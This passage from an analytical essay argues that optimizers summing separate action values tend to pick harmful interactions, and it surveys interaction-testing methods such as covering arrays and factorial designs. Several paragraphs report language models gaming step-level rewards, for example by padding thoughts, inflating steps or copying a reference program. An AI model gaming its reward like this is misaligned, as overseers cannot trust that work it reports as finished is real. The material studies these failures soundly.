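Harmful pairs are equally common in both groups, but an optimizer that looks for an untried pair with a high sum picks a harmful one about a third of the time. If a pair seems excellent and nobody does it, the most likely explanation may be that somebody already found it harmful. The additive learner with few records of a harmful pair chose it for much the same reason.

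The effect disappears if the optimizer only picks combinations that people already carry out. It is weaker when a combination is untried because it is new. If two products went on sale last week, nobody has had time to learn to avoid using them together, so the lack of records is weak evidence about how they interact.

### Screening one part at a time

Checking each action separately makes plans safer overall, but interactions then account for a larger share of the harmful plans that pass. Suppose that of 100 high-scoring plans, 60 are harmful because of a single action, 10 are harmful only through an interaction, and 30 are harmless. A reviewer who rejects every plan with a harmful action leaves 40 plans, of which 10 are harmful, all through an interaction.

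The screen is worth having because it cuts the share of harmful plans from 70% to 25%. But if the optimizer carries out one of the remaining plans, the chance that it contains a harmful interaction has risen from 10% to 25%. This chance rises because the screen removes other plans the optimizer could have chosen, not because it creates new dangers. A reviewer who judges the screen by how many harmful parts it catches will consider it a success, and may become less careful when the chosen plan is more likely to contain a harmful interaction.

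The mix shifts more when more plans fail the screen. If only 5 of the 100 plans had a harmful part and 10 had a harmful interaction, screening would raise the share with a harmful interaction from 10% to 10.5%. The agent updates that Zhang and colleagues tested are the extreme case, because every combination containing an update that was unsafe alone had already been removed, so the only failures left came from interactions.

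### Actions that do the same job

When one need is urgent, every action that meets it scores highly, so a search that adds up the actions' individual scores fills its plan with actions that do the same job.

Suppose a room is at 10 °C, its occupants want 20 °C, and each of five heaters would raise the temperature by 5 degrees. If we score a set of heaters by how many degrees closer it brings the room to the target, each heater alone is worth 5 points. Two heaters reach the target and are worth 10 points. Three overshoot to 25 °C and are worth only 5. All five heat the room to 35 °C, which is 5 degrees further from the target than it started, so they are worth −5. An optimizer using an additive model would turn on all five, because the model estimates their combined value at 25 points.

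When an optimizer chooses actions that substitute for each other, the result is usually waste rather than damage. Suppose a shopper can buy three things, and that on its own an alarm clock is worth 10 points, an umbrella 7 and a torch 6. An additive model recommends three alarm clocks, for an estimated 30 points, but three clocks are worth no more than the 10 points of one. A clock, an umbrella and a torch would have been worth 23. The model chose substitutes because it picked the item with the highest individual value each time. Damage occurs when too much of an effect is dangerous, as with heat or medicine, or when someone accepts a risk because they wrongly believe several safeguards will protect them independently.

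Similar actions are less of a problem if the optimizer measures their values again from the new baseline after each step. Once two heaters have warmed the room, turning on a third has negative value, so the optimizer will leave it off.

### How Goodhart's law applies

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms by which optimizing a measure can break its link with the goal:

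- Regressional: selecting for a high score also selects for random error, as in the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the search reaches situations where the relationship between the measure and the goal is different.
- Causal: acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. For example, building many windmills in one area can slow the wind that made the site attractive.
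- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the measure.

The growth of additive plans closely matches a form of extremal Goodhart that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They describe a model that leaves out the higher-order terms of a polynomial because those terms are small in the data, after which selection moves to where they are large. Let xᵢ be 1 if a plan includes action i and 0 if it doesn't. The plan's value relative to doing nothing is then

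v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + I₁₂x₁x₂ + I₁₃x₁x₃ + …

with further terms for three or more actions. An additive model keeps only the terms with a single x. It fits well if most plans in the data contain two or three actions, because nearly all the products are then zero. When the optimizer sets all 20 values of x to 1, every one of the 190 pair terms counts.

Combinations that people avoid fit the same category. Manheim and Garrabrant say that models are most often insufficient because people build them from observations of a system before anyone has optimized it. Ordinary caution keeps harmful combinations rare in such data, and the model doesn't account for that caution.

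Causal Goodhart can occur without a missing interaction. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a hypothetical model that scores written answers and has learned to reward length, because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. The error is in the value given to length, so adding an interaction term would not fix it.

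An attacker can literally seek out unmodelled interactions. If the attacker knows that a reviewer checks each part of a plan separately, they can split a harmful plan into parts that each pass. The attacker's value model includes the interaction, while the reviewer's doesn't. An optimizer without such knowledge can't aim at an interaction and can at most end up searching where harmful ones are more common.

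Whether heavy optimization causes harm or only wastes effort may depend on how extreme the errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that which case holds depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Omitted interactions that are rare but disastrous produce occasional discrepancies of this size. Applying the result to these interactions still requires some link between large discrepancies and high estimates.

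According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalized the related idea that an AI making optimal use of resources can cause a catastrophe if its goal omits some of what people care about. Even an optimizer with a complete goal can fail to model an interaction, as when a household values every outcome of its cleaning correctly but doesn't predict the gas.

### Experiments with step-by-step rewards

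Some methods for training language models score each step of a solution and add up the scores, which gives the optimizer an additive value model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three models on mathematics problems this way, crediting each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Training collapsed almost at once. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the models learning to write out thoughts about a problem, which scored well, without ever solving it.

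They then replaced the sum with the lowest score among the steps, so that adding good steps could no longer make up for a bad one. Training became stable and matched the results of rewarding correct final answers with about 30% as many training steps. Some models still exploited the scoring by writing only one step or none at all. Cheng and colleagues reduced the exploitation further by checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems.

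This is good evidence that optimizers exploit sums, but it is less clear that interactions caused the problem. Thinking and solving are complements, since thoughts about a problem are worth no marks until someone writes down a solution. But a scorer that gives points for thoughts alone has got a component value wrong. Taking the lowest score doesn't account for interactions either, since it would value the two bathroom cleaners together at 2 points, the lower of their separate values.

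Two other papers describe optimizers adding parts to raise a score. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes "step inflation", in which models split simple operations into needlessly small steps to increase the fraction of correct ones. If four steps out of five are correct, the fraction is 80%. Splitting the four correct steps into 19 raises it to 95% without improving the solution. With a different reward, the models put everything into one step and scored one out of one. *T1* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks in a computer terminal, warns that a reward for the number of tests passed can lead to uncontrolled growth in the number of turns an agent takes. Both results show that the reward can determine how large a plan becomes, but neither shows that the added parts interacted harmfully.

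### Experiments with incomplete models

A model can be unbiased on past decisions and badly biased on the decisions that an optimizer picks. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) demonstrate this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with a simulation of matching refugees to cities. They built the simulation so that no policy could raise employment above the level under random assignment. A standard method still predicted that its chosen assignments would raise employment by around 60%, within the 22–75% range of improvements claimed in published studies.

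Researchers often defend such predictions by choosing decisions with one half of the data and evaluating them with the other. This works against independent random errors, but Bastani and colleagues prove that large false gains can remain if both models have the wrong form, even with unlimited data. Similarly, two additive models trained on separate records would both rate a harmful pair as excellent, because both leave out the same interaction. Their simulation isn't specifically about interactions, so it doesn't show how much of the problem in practice comes from leaving them out.

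The effect on the chosen decision can be large. *Adaptive Conditional Residual Sampling for Spectral Risk Optimisation under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) tests a method that first searches a simplified model and then improves the result using the true objective. In one set of problems, the simplified model was wrong partly because a correlation depended on the decision itself. The decisions that scored best under this model had a median regret of 23.9, where regret measures how far a decision falls short of the best one. Local improvement against the true objective reduced this to 0.5. The same procedure started from random points gave a median regret of 14.3, so the simplified model was useful for choosing where to start, even though it was unreliable for choosing the final decision.

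None of these experiments isolates selection for harmful interactions. To do that, researchers would have to count the harmful interactions in an optimizer's top-scoring plans and in random plans of the same size. The experiment in which a factored learner failed on a grid full of pits comes closer, but its designers placed the pits there.

### If most interactions are weak

The number of pairs matters less if nearly all of them hardly interact. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) studied how several settings affect the growth of thin crystal films. For each pair of settings, it estimated the fraction of their joint effect that a sum of separate effects can't explain. The largest fraction was 12%, for temperature and oxygen flow, and pairs involving radio-frequency power or argon flow ranged from 1.7% to 4.3%, so an additive description of this process is fairly accurate.

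*Efficient optimization of expensive black-box simulators via marginal means* (2025) similarly reports that three standard engineering test problems are close to additive after a change of scale, though a fourth test function is not. Its optimization method uses this structure and improves somewhat on existing methods. The paper also warns that methods that rely on a model of the whole problem can do worse than a simple benchmark when the model fits poorly.

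Even weak interactions can ruin a large plan if they tend to be harmful. With 20 actions worth 1 point each, an average loss of about 0.105 points per pair is enough to cancel the benefit. With 100 actions, about 0.02 points is enough. If weak interactions are as often good as bad, they mostly cancel out, and the plan is worth about the sum of its actions' individual values.

An average over all settings can also understate how much an interaction matters where the optimizer ends up. In the crystal films, the interaction between temperature and oxygen flow had its largest effect near the best growing conditions, where it lowered the property under study by a further 40 millielectronvolts. That interaction helped, but a harmful one could also be strongest near the apparent optimum.

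### If the value model is a neural network

Neural networks can represent interactions, so an optimizer that uses one need not leave them out. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) tested whether networks learn the interactions they can represent. In one task, a network predicted the signal from a simulated pulse sensor for different amounts of skin pigment and blood. Its overall error had largely stopped falling after 10,000 training steps. Learning the interaction took at least ten times as long, even for combinations in the training data, because the interaction made up only 0.3% of the response's energy.

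The network's results on combinations outside its training data depended heavily on what that data contained. The table covers real measurements of drugs acting on yeast and of cells in which researchers had activated pairs of genes. A model that predicted no interaction would have an error of 1.

| What the training data included | Share of the true interaction recovered | Interaction error |
|---|---|---|
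| The same two drugs at surrounding doses | 97–98% | 0.22–0.30 |
| The same genes, each in other pairs | 66% | 0.92 |
| Neither gene in any other pair | 41% | 1.05 |

The errors for genes are high because the network also predicted large effects unrelated to the true interaction. For pairs in which neither gene had appeared in a combination before, an additive prediction would have been slightly more accurate. Gijsen and colleagues cite earlier work by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues in which deep-learning models also failed to beat simple additive predictions for pairs of genes.

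When Gijsen and colleagues withheld three quarters of the pulse sensor's conditions, the network's overall error in one region was only about 17% of the response, but it recovered just 5% of the interaction. The network also predicted some interactions when they had removed all of them from the simulator.

False interactions in a neural network's estimates bring back the optimizer's curse, because a search for the highest score will favour combinations with an estimated benefit that doesn't exist. An additive model can't make this error. Switching to a neural network may therefore replace plans that contain an overlooked harm with plans that rely on a false benefit, unless the training data includes enough real combinations. Bastani and colleagues also point out that techniques to prevent overfitting push a model's estimates towards zero where data is scarce. A network may then behave like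 an additive model for exactly the combinations that people avoid.

### If better optimizers understand the world better

A more capable system may search more widely, but it may also predict more interactions. Suppose an additive optimizer moves from 20 possible actions to 30. The number of pairs of actions rises from 190 to 435, so the value model has to learn about 56% of the harmful interactions to keep the expected loss the same. A system that learned nine-tenths of them would be much safer than before, despite its larger plans.

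In *Kevin* (2025), researchers trained language models to write fast programs for graphics processors. A small model often collected the reward by copying the reference program it was supposed to improve. The researchers wrote that such cheating typically emerges when a task is too hard for the model, and they switched to a stronger one. The stronger model still took a shortcut, rewriting easy operations and leaving the ones worth speeding up untouched, until the researchers introduced stricter checks.

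The stronger model was better at the task, but its work was scored with the same reward. An optimizer's ability to predict an interaction helps only if the interaction affects the score. A planning system might correctly predict that two cleaners produce poisonous gas together, but if its instructions are to maximize a sum of cleaning scores, it will still recommend using both.

### Good combinations that the search misses

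Additive search also misses helpful interactions, such as those between a lamp and its bulb or between a factory's new machines and new training. An optimizer that sought out unmodelled interactions would find some of these combinations.

This objection weakens the claim that optimizers seek out these combinations, but not the concern about harm, because a harmful plan makes people worse off while a missed opportunity leaves them where they were. Ignoring interactions can also keep people safe. A search that adds up solo values avoids any action with a negative solo value, along with every harmful combination that contains one. It typically fails by combining actions that are good individually but interact badly.

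### The claim that survives

An optimizer doesn't select for harmful interactions merely because its value model leaves them out. It picks them more often than a random choice among the same candidates would if

P(harmful unmodelled interaction | highest estimate) > P(harmful unmodelled interaction)

Optimizers have more pairs of actions that could interact as plans grow, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of actions. This gives a strong reason to expect them to favor combinations with unmodelled interactions when plan size is unlimited and harmful interactions outweigh helpful ones. Missing records, screening actions individually and overlap between actions can each have the same effect in a plan of fixed size. The experiments show that optimizers exploit summed values and incomplete models, but they don't establish how often the resulting harm comes from interactions.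 Someone who limits a plan to a few familiar actions with different purposes, and compares only combinations that people already carry out, has little reason to think that picking the highest estimate makes a harmful interaction more likely.

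## How to check a combination before acting on it

Anyone whose plan is larger or less familiar than that needs to look for interactions, and how hard to look depends on how common interactions are. Nobody has a representative sample of human plans, but engineers and software testers have counted interactions in their own fields.

### How common strong interactions are

Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, analysed 113 sets of results from published experiments in which researchers tested every combination of at least three factors, each at two settings. Li called an effect "active" if a statistical test distinguished it from the many small effects in the same data.

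| Type of effect | Number examined | Active | Share active (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect of one factor | 410 | 170 | 41% (37–46%) |
| Interaction of two factors | 569 | 63 | 11% (9–14%) |
| Interaction of three factors | 383 | 26 | 6.8% (4.5–9.8%) |
| Interaction of four factors | 141 | 4 | 2.8% (0.8–7.1%) |

Li's commentary also gives 7.4% for two factors and 2.2% for three, but those figures don't match the counts.

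An interaction is less likely to be active the more factors it involves, but a big system has many more of these larger combinations. Li estimates that a system with a dozen factors will have around 22 active interactions, about 7 among its 66 pairs and 15 among its 220 triples. Most are fairly small. The median main effect was about four times as large as the median two-factor interaction, although many interactions exceeded the median main effect.

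Most of the active pairwise interactions also raised the outcome, whether the main effects raised or lowered it. Adding up separate effects will therefore often overestimate a reduction in friction or noise.

Li warns that the percentages may be too high, because researchers often run a full experiment only after cheaper tests have eliminated the inactive factors. The percentages are also little evidence for or against interactions that cause rare, severe harms, because the researchers chose settings they were willing to try in every combination, and an accident that happens once in a thousand uses would almost never occur in a 16-run experiment.

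Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, used 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing scientific data to count how many conditions had to coincide before the software failed. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when set to high power for 20 minutes, the number is two. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that 67% of the failures needed one condition, 93% needed at most two, and 98% needed at most three.

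A failure that needs only one condition is like an action that is harmful by itself. The other 33% of failures are closer to combinations of harmless parts. About four fifths of those needed two conditions and the rest needed three or more, so a team that tested every part separately and then every pair could still miss about a fifth of this 33%.

Kuhn and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies. No failure in web browser and server software needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2012) describes one device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

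These samples contain only failures that someone noticed and traced. Of the 342 recalls, 233 had too little information to count the conditions. Complicated failures may be overrepresented among those 233 because they are harder to reproduce. A disaster that needs eight conditions and hasn't happened yet isn't in any database. The counts also give a trivial error the same weight as a fatal one, so detecting 98% of failures doesn't mean preventing 98% of the harm. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

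### Full and fractional tests

If a plan is fixed and someone can try it safely, for example on a copy of a computer system, the simplest check is to try the whole plan. One trial of ten actions includes all 45 pairs and every larger group. More tests are needed if people might later skip some of the actions, or if the trial goes badly and they want to know why.

A full factorial test tries every combination, which takes 8 tests for three actions and 1,024 for ten. Testers can then calculate every interaction with the formulas used for the cleaners and the nurses. A fractional factorial design uses only some of the combinations, chosen so that testers can still estimate each action's average effect. One of Li's examples covers seven factors in 8 tests instead of 128.

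Running fewer tests mixes some effects together, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose action a has no effect, while b and c are harmless alone but together lower the score by 10 points. The eight possible tests divide into two halves.

| First half | Value | Second half | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0 | None | 0 |
| b only | 0 | a and b | 0 |
| c only | 0 | a and c | 0 |
| a, b and c | −10 | b and c | −10 |

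If a team runs only the first half, the tests with a average −5 and those without it average 0, so a seems to subtract 5 points, as do b and c. The team can't tell a's effect from the interaction between b and c, because in these four tests a is present exactly when b and c are both present or both absent. In the second half the pattern is reversed, and a seems to add 5 points. Averaging the two estimates gives the correct effect of 0, but that requires all eight tests.

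Fractional designs are a poor safety check when the concern is interactions that they confound with main effects, though they are a reasonable way to save effort when those interactions are probably small. Meyer and Box (1992), in *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments*, show that conventional analysis of highly fractionated designs can miss both interactions and the important factors involved in them. They propose calculating the probability that each factor is active while allowing for interactions.

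### Covering every pair in six tests

A covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once, but it isn't designed to estimate each effect. For ten actions that can each be on or off, six tests are enough.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | on | on | on | on | on | on | – | – | – | – |
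| 3 | on | on | on | – | – | – | on | on | on | – |
| 4 | on | – | – | on | on | – | on | on | – | on |
| 5 | – | on | – | on | – | on | on | – | on | on |
| 6 | – | – | on | – | on | on | – | on | on | on |

For any two actions, at least one test has both on, one has both off, and two have one on without the other, so that each action is tested without the other. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) explains the construction. Each action is on in a different set of three of the last five tests. Any two such sets overlap, so every two actions are on together at least once. Because the sets differ, each action is also on at least once without the other. Every action is off in test 1.

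Testing every setting of every pair among ten on-off actions takes at least six tests. Covering every three actions takes 12 tests, and covering every four takes 24. The number of tests grows slowly as the number of actions increases. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) documents software that covers all pairs of 20 on-off actions in eight tests, out of more than a million combinations.

If only test 4 fails, the team can also use the array to narrow down the cause. Suppose the harm always occurs when two particular actions are on together. Test 4 contains 15 pairs of actions, but 12 of them also each appear in a test that passed, which rules them out. That leaves A with J, D with H, and E with G, which the team can test separately.

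If all six tests pass, every pair has been harmless at least once, in the outcomes that someone measured. This is much weaker than finding that the whole plan is safe:

- No test has more than six actions on, so anyone who intends to carry out all ten needs a seventh test.
- Of the 120 possible triples, 30 are never all on together. If A, B and J were the three nurses' days off, all six tests would pass and the ward would still end up unattended.
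- A and J are on together only in test 4. If G happens to prevent the harm that they cause, nobody will see it.
- A pair that causes harm one time in ten will usually pass a single test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials without harm.

The order of actions can matter too. Kuhn and colleagues caution that covering arrays may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. Testers who can restore the starting state can run the steps once forwards and once backwards, so that every pair of steps occurs in both orders.

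Pairwise testing, which covers every pair of input values, has had mixed results. Kuhn and colleagues say it may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs, and consider it insufficient for critical software. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it found over 80% of two kinds of bug but only about half of two other kinds. NIST now recommends covering groups of four to six settings for strong assurance, but its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says there is still no guarantee of finding every defect.

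### Looking only among parts with large effects

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to assume that interactions occur mainly among factors that have large effects on their own. Statisticians call this effect heredity. The strict version requires both factors in a pair to have large effects before the pair is tested, while a looser version requires only one.

Li's data supports this as a general tendency. Two factors interacted in 33% of cases if both had active main effects, in 4.5% if one did, and in 0.48% if neither did. For three factors, the rate was 15% if all had active main effects and 1.2% if none did.

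One of Li's examples shows how the strict rule can fail. The experiment measured how seven factors affect the drag in a clutch. Factor D had a main effect of only 0.067 foot-pounds, compared with 3.01 for the largest. Yet D was in five of the nine active pairwise interactions, and its interaction with factor G was more than 13 times as large as D's main effect. The strict rule would have missed all five, while the looser rule would have kept them because D's partners all had active main effects.

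Neither version would find an interaction between two factors that both lack active main effects. The 0.48% rate of active interactions for such pairs is small but uncertain, because the published totals imply that it comes from one active interaction among about 208 pairs. Even if the rate is accurate, 20 such factors form 190 pairs, which would contain about one active interaction on average.

The assumption is more dangerous when people apply it to solo effects instead of averages. In a full factorial test, the two inert ingredients that do 10 points of harm together each have an average effect of 5 (0 without the other, 10 with it), so an experimenter would notice both. Someone who tries each ingredient alone finds an effect of 0 twice and drops the pair from further testing. Solo tests always miss joint side effects in this way. An action can also have a large effect on one outcome and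 none on another. Bleach cleans tiles well, but on its own it adds no chloramine to the room.

Heredity is therefore a good way to decide which pairs to test first, but a bad reason to declare the rest safe.

### Listing and matching without a test

Some combinations are too dangerous or expensive to try. People can still list what each action requires, uses up, removes or disables, and leaves behind, and then look for matches across actions. This covers the main causes of joint harm, such as a missing safeguard or an exhausted budget.

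Suppose a small company plans four changes for the same week, and its storage system has 1,000 GB free.

| Change | Requires | Uses up | Removes | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace the backup program | Someone who reads the emails it sends when a backup fails | 600 GB | The old program, which showed failures on the manager's screen | New daily backups |
| 2. Switch off automatic emails | Nobody who depends on them | Nothing | All automatic emails | Quieter inboxes |
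| 3. Delete each backup after a month | Newer backups that work | Nothing | Older copies | 200 GB of free space |
| 4. Copy finished projects to an archive and delete the originals | A backup in case the copying damages files | 500 GB | The originals | An archive |

Each change is harmless alone. For example, switching off the emails does no damage while the old program still shows failures on the manager's screen. The company can look for trouble among the changes in four steps:

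1. Look for each requirement among the things that other changes remove. Change 1 requires emails and change 2 removes them, so the new backup program could fail for weeks without anyone knowing.
2. Add up what the changes use. Changes 1 and 4 need 1,100 GB together, which is 100 GB more than the company has.
3. Look at what each change leaves behind and ask what it makes possible. The 200 GB from change 3 solves the storage problem, so this match is helpful.
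4. Write down the situation after all the changes and repeat the first three steps. A month later, the company might have a backup program that has never worked, no warnings, no older copies and no original project files.

If the new program has failed from the start and the copying damaged some files, those files are gone for good. All four changes contribute to this loss, because the company could have prevented or repaired the damage if it still had the old program, the emails, the older copies or the original files.

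The remedy takes little extra work. The company can keep the emails about backup failures when it switches off the rest, install the new program, and check that it can restore a file. It can then delete the old backups, which frees enough space for the archive, and finally move the projects.

Adding up what a plan uses works for any number of actions, so it can find problems that testing pairs would miss. If a ward can spare two nurses on a given day and three ask for that day off, any two requests would be fine together, but the manager can see that all three would leave the ward short without testing any combinations. The method also works for actions that have no effect alone, because it doesn't depend on the value of each action by itself.

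The main weakness of the list is that people can use it to find only the interactions they know enough to write down. A householder who doesn't know any chemistry could list "leaves bleach on the tiles" and see no match with the ammonia cleaner, though the householder would at least know to look up what bleach reacts with. People can also miss a match if one writes "emails" and another writes "notifications". People planning different changes need to share one list, and someone has to spend time ruling out matches that turn out not to matter.

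Zhang and colleagues automated a related procedure for the AI agents whose updates were safe alone but sometimes failed together. Their program records which memories, instructions and tools have interacted or plausibly could. When an update arrives, the program looks for new interactions only near the parts that changed, and a language model discards the implausible ones. Before the agent acts, the program checks any recorded group whose members are all in use. The table compares the program with other safety checks on the pairs of updates that had each passed separately.

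| Check | Failures in AgentDojo (157 pairs) | Failures in Agent-SafetyBench (11 pairs) | Failures in Agent Security Bench (1,243 pairs) | Seconds added per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 | 19 | – |
| Check every action | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80.5–139.5 |
| Retest the whole harness after updates | 6 | 1 | 5 | 77.1–137.8 |
| Retest selected changes | 8 | 1 | 5 | 17.4–33.8 |
| Check recorded groups | 2 | 0 | 1 | 19.8–32.5 |

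Checking recorded groups prevented nearly as many failures as checking every action, although it examined only 20% to 34% of the actions. Retesting the whole harness did worse, probably because the retests didn't trigger every interaction. When Zhang and colleagues searched two steps away from a change, four failures remained in AgentDojo, compared with two when they searched three steps away. These results suggest that looking for connections first can make a thorough check practical, but they all come from the team that designed the method, and the numbers of remaining failures are small.

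### Choosing when some pairs remain untested

Even after testing and matching, most large plans will contain pairs of actions that nobody has examined. Several rules can reduce the danger from these pairs, but each one also blocks or delays some good plans.

The easiest check is to describe the predicted end state and judge it as a whole. The company's managers might approve each of the four changes separately, yet object immediately to an untested backup program with no warnings and no older copies. This check catches interactions in how people value results, and small harms that add up. It misses effects that nobody predicted. It is also slow, so it is practical for a few finalists but not for a thousand candidates. People may also reject an unfamiliar end state that would have served them well.

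Keeping plans small limits the number of pairs in each plan, but a company that makes ten lasting changes two at a time still ends up with 45 pairs, so it has to count the earlier changes still in place. A size limit can also separate actions that depend on each other, such as the factory's new machines and new training.

Planners can also prefer combinations that have a record of past use. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes ways to measure what share of all combinations an existing set of tests covers, and planners can measure the coverage of past plans in the same way. If a team has used A, B and C together, and C, D and E together, it has a record for six of the ten pairs among the five actions. A record is more reliable when it is longer and when the past conditions were similar to the current ones. Even after 50 uses without harm, the true rate of harm could still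 be as high as about 6%. A team that always chooses combinations with a record will never discover a better one unless someone else tries it first.

A less rigid version charges a penalty for each untested pair:

score = sum of solo values − c × number of untested pairs

Suppose each of the five actions is worth 2 points and each untested pair carries a penalty of c. Doing all five scores 10 − 4c, because four pairs are untested, while doing only A, B and C scores 6. The team should do all five if c is below 1 and only A, B and C if c is above 1. A sensible value for c is the average loss the team expects from an untested pair, after allowing for helpful interactions. If c is too high, the team gives up good combinations, and if it is too low, the penalty doesn't affect the team's choice.

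The team can also use the penalty to estimate when a test is worth running. If two actions are worth 1 point each and have a 2% chance of an interaction that subtracts 10, doing both leaves the team at −8 when the interaction occurs. A test that reliably reveals the problem lets the team do just one action and keep 1 point. It saves 9 points 2% of the time, an average of 0.18 points, so it is worth running if it uses up no more than that.

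An average penalty works poorly for catastrophes. If one pair in ten thousand could kill someone, a penalty large enough to prevent it may also prevent nearly every other new combination. It makes more sense to use the lists to identify pairs with a plausible route to severe harm, and to refuse those until someone has tested or understood them. This will also rule out some pairs that are harmless and useful.

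Finally, people can stagger the steps, starting with those that are easiest to undo and leaving deletions and other permanent changes until last. After each step, they check the results and value the next step from the new baseline. Li found some support for adjusting one thing at a time in response to results. In simulations of engineering design, a method that did this while systematically varying the outside conditions improved designs far more on average than the alternatives. Those simulations measured how consistently a product performed, so they don't show how well the method prevents rare accidents.

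Staggering the changes delays their benefits, and it can leave people worse off between steps if the first is harmful without the second. It also requires waiting long enough for problems to appear. If a failed backup goes unnoticed for a month and the company makes one change a week, it will make several more changes before anyone learns of the failure. Reversing a step also may not reverse its effect, since a person who puts the ammonia cleaner back on the shelf has already breathed the gas.
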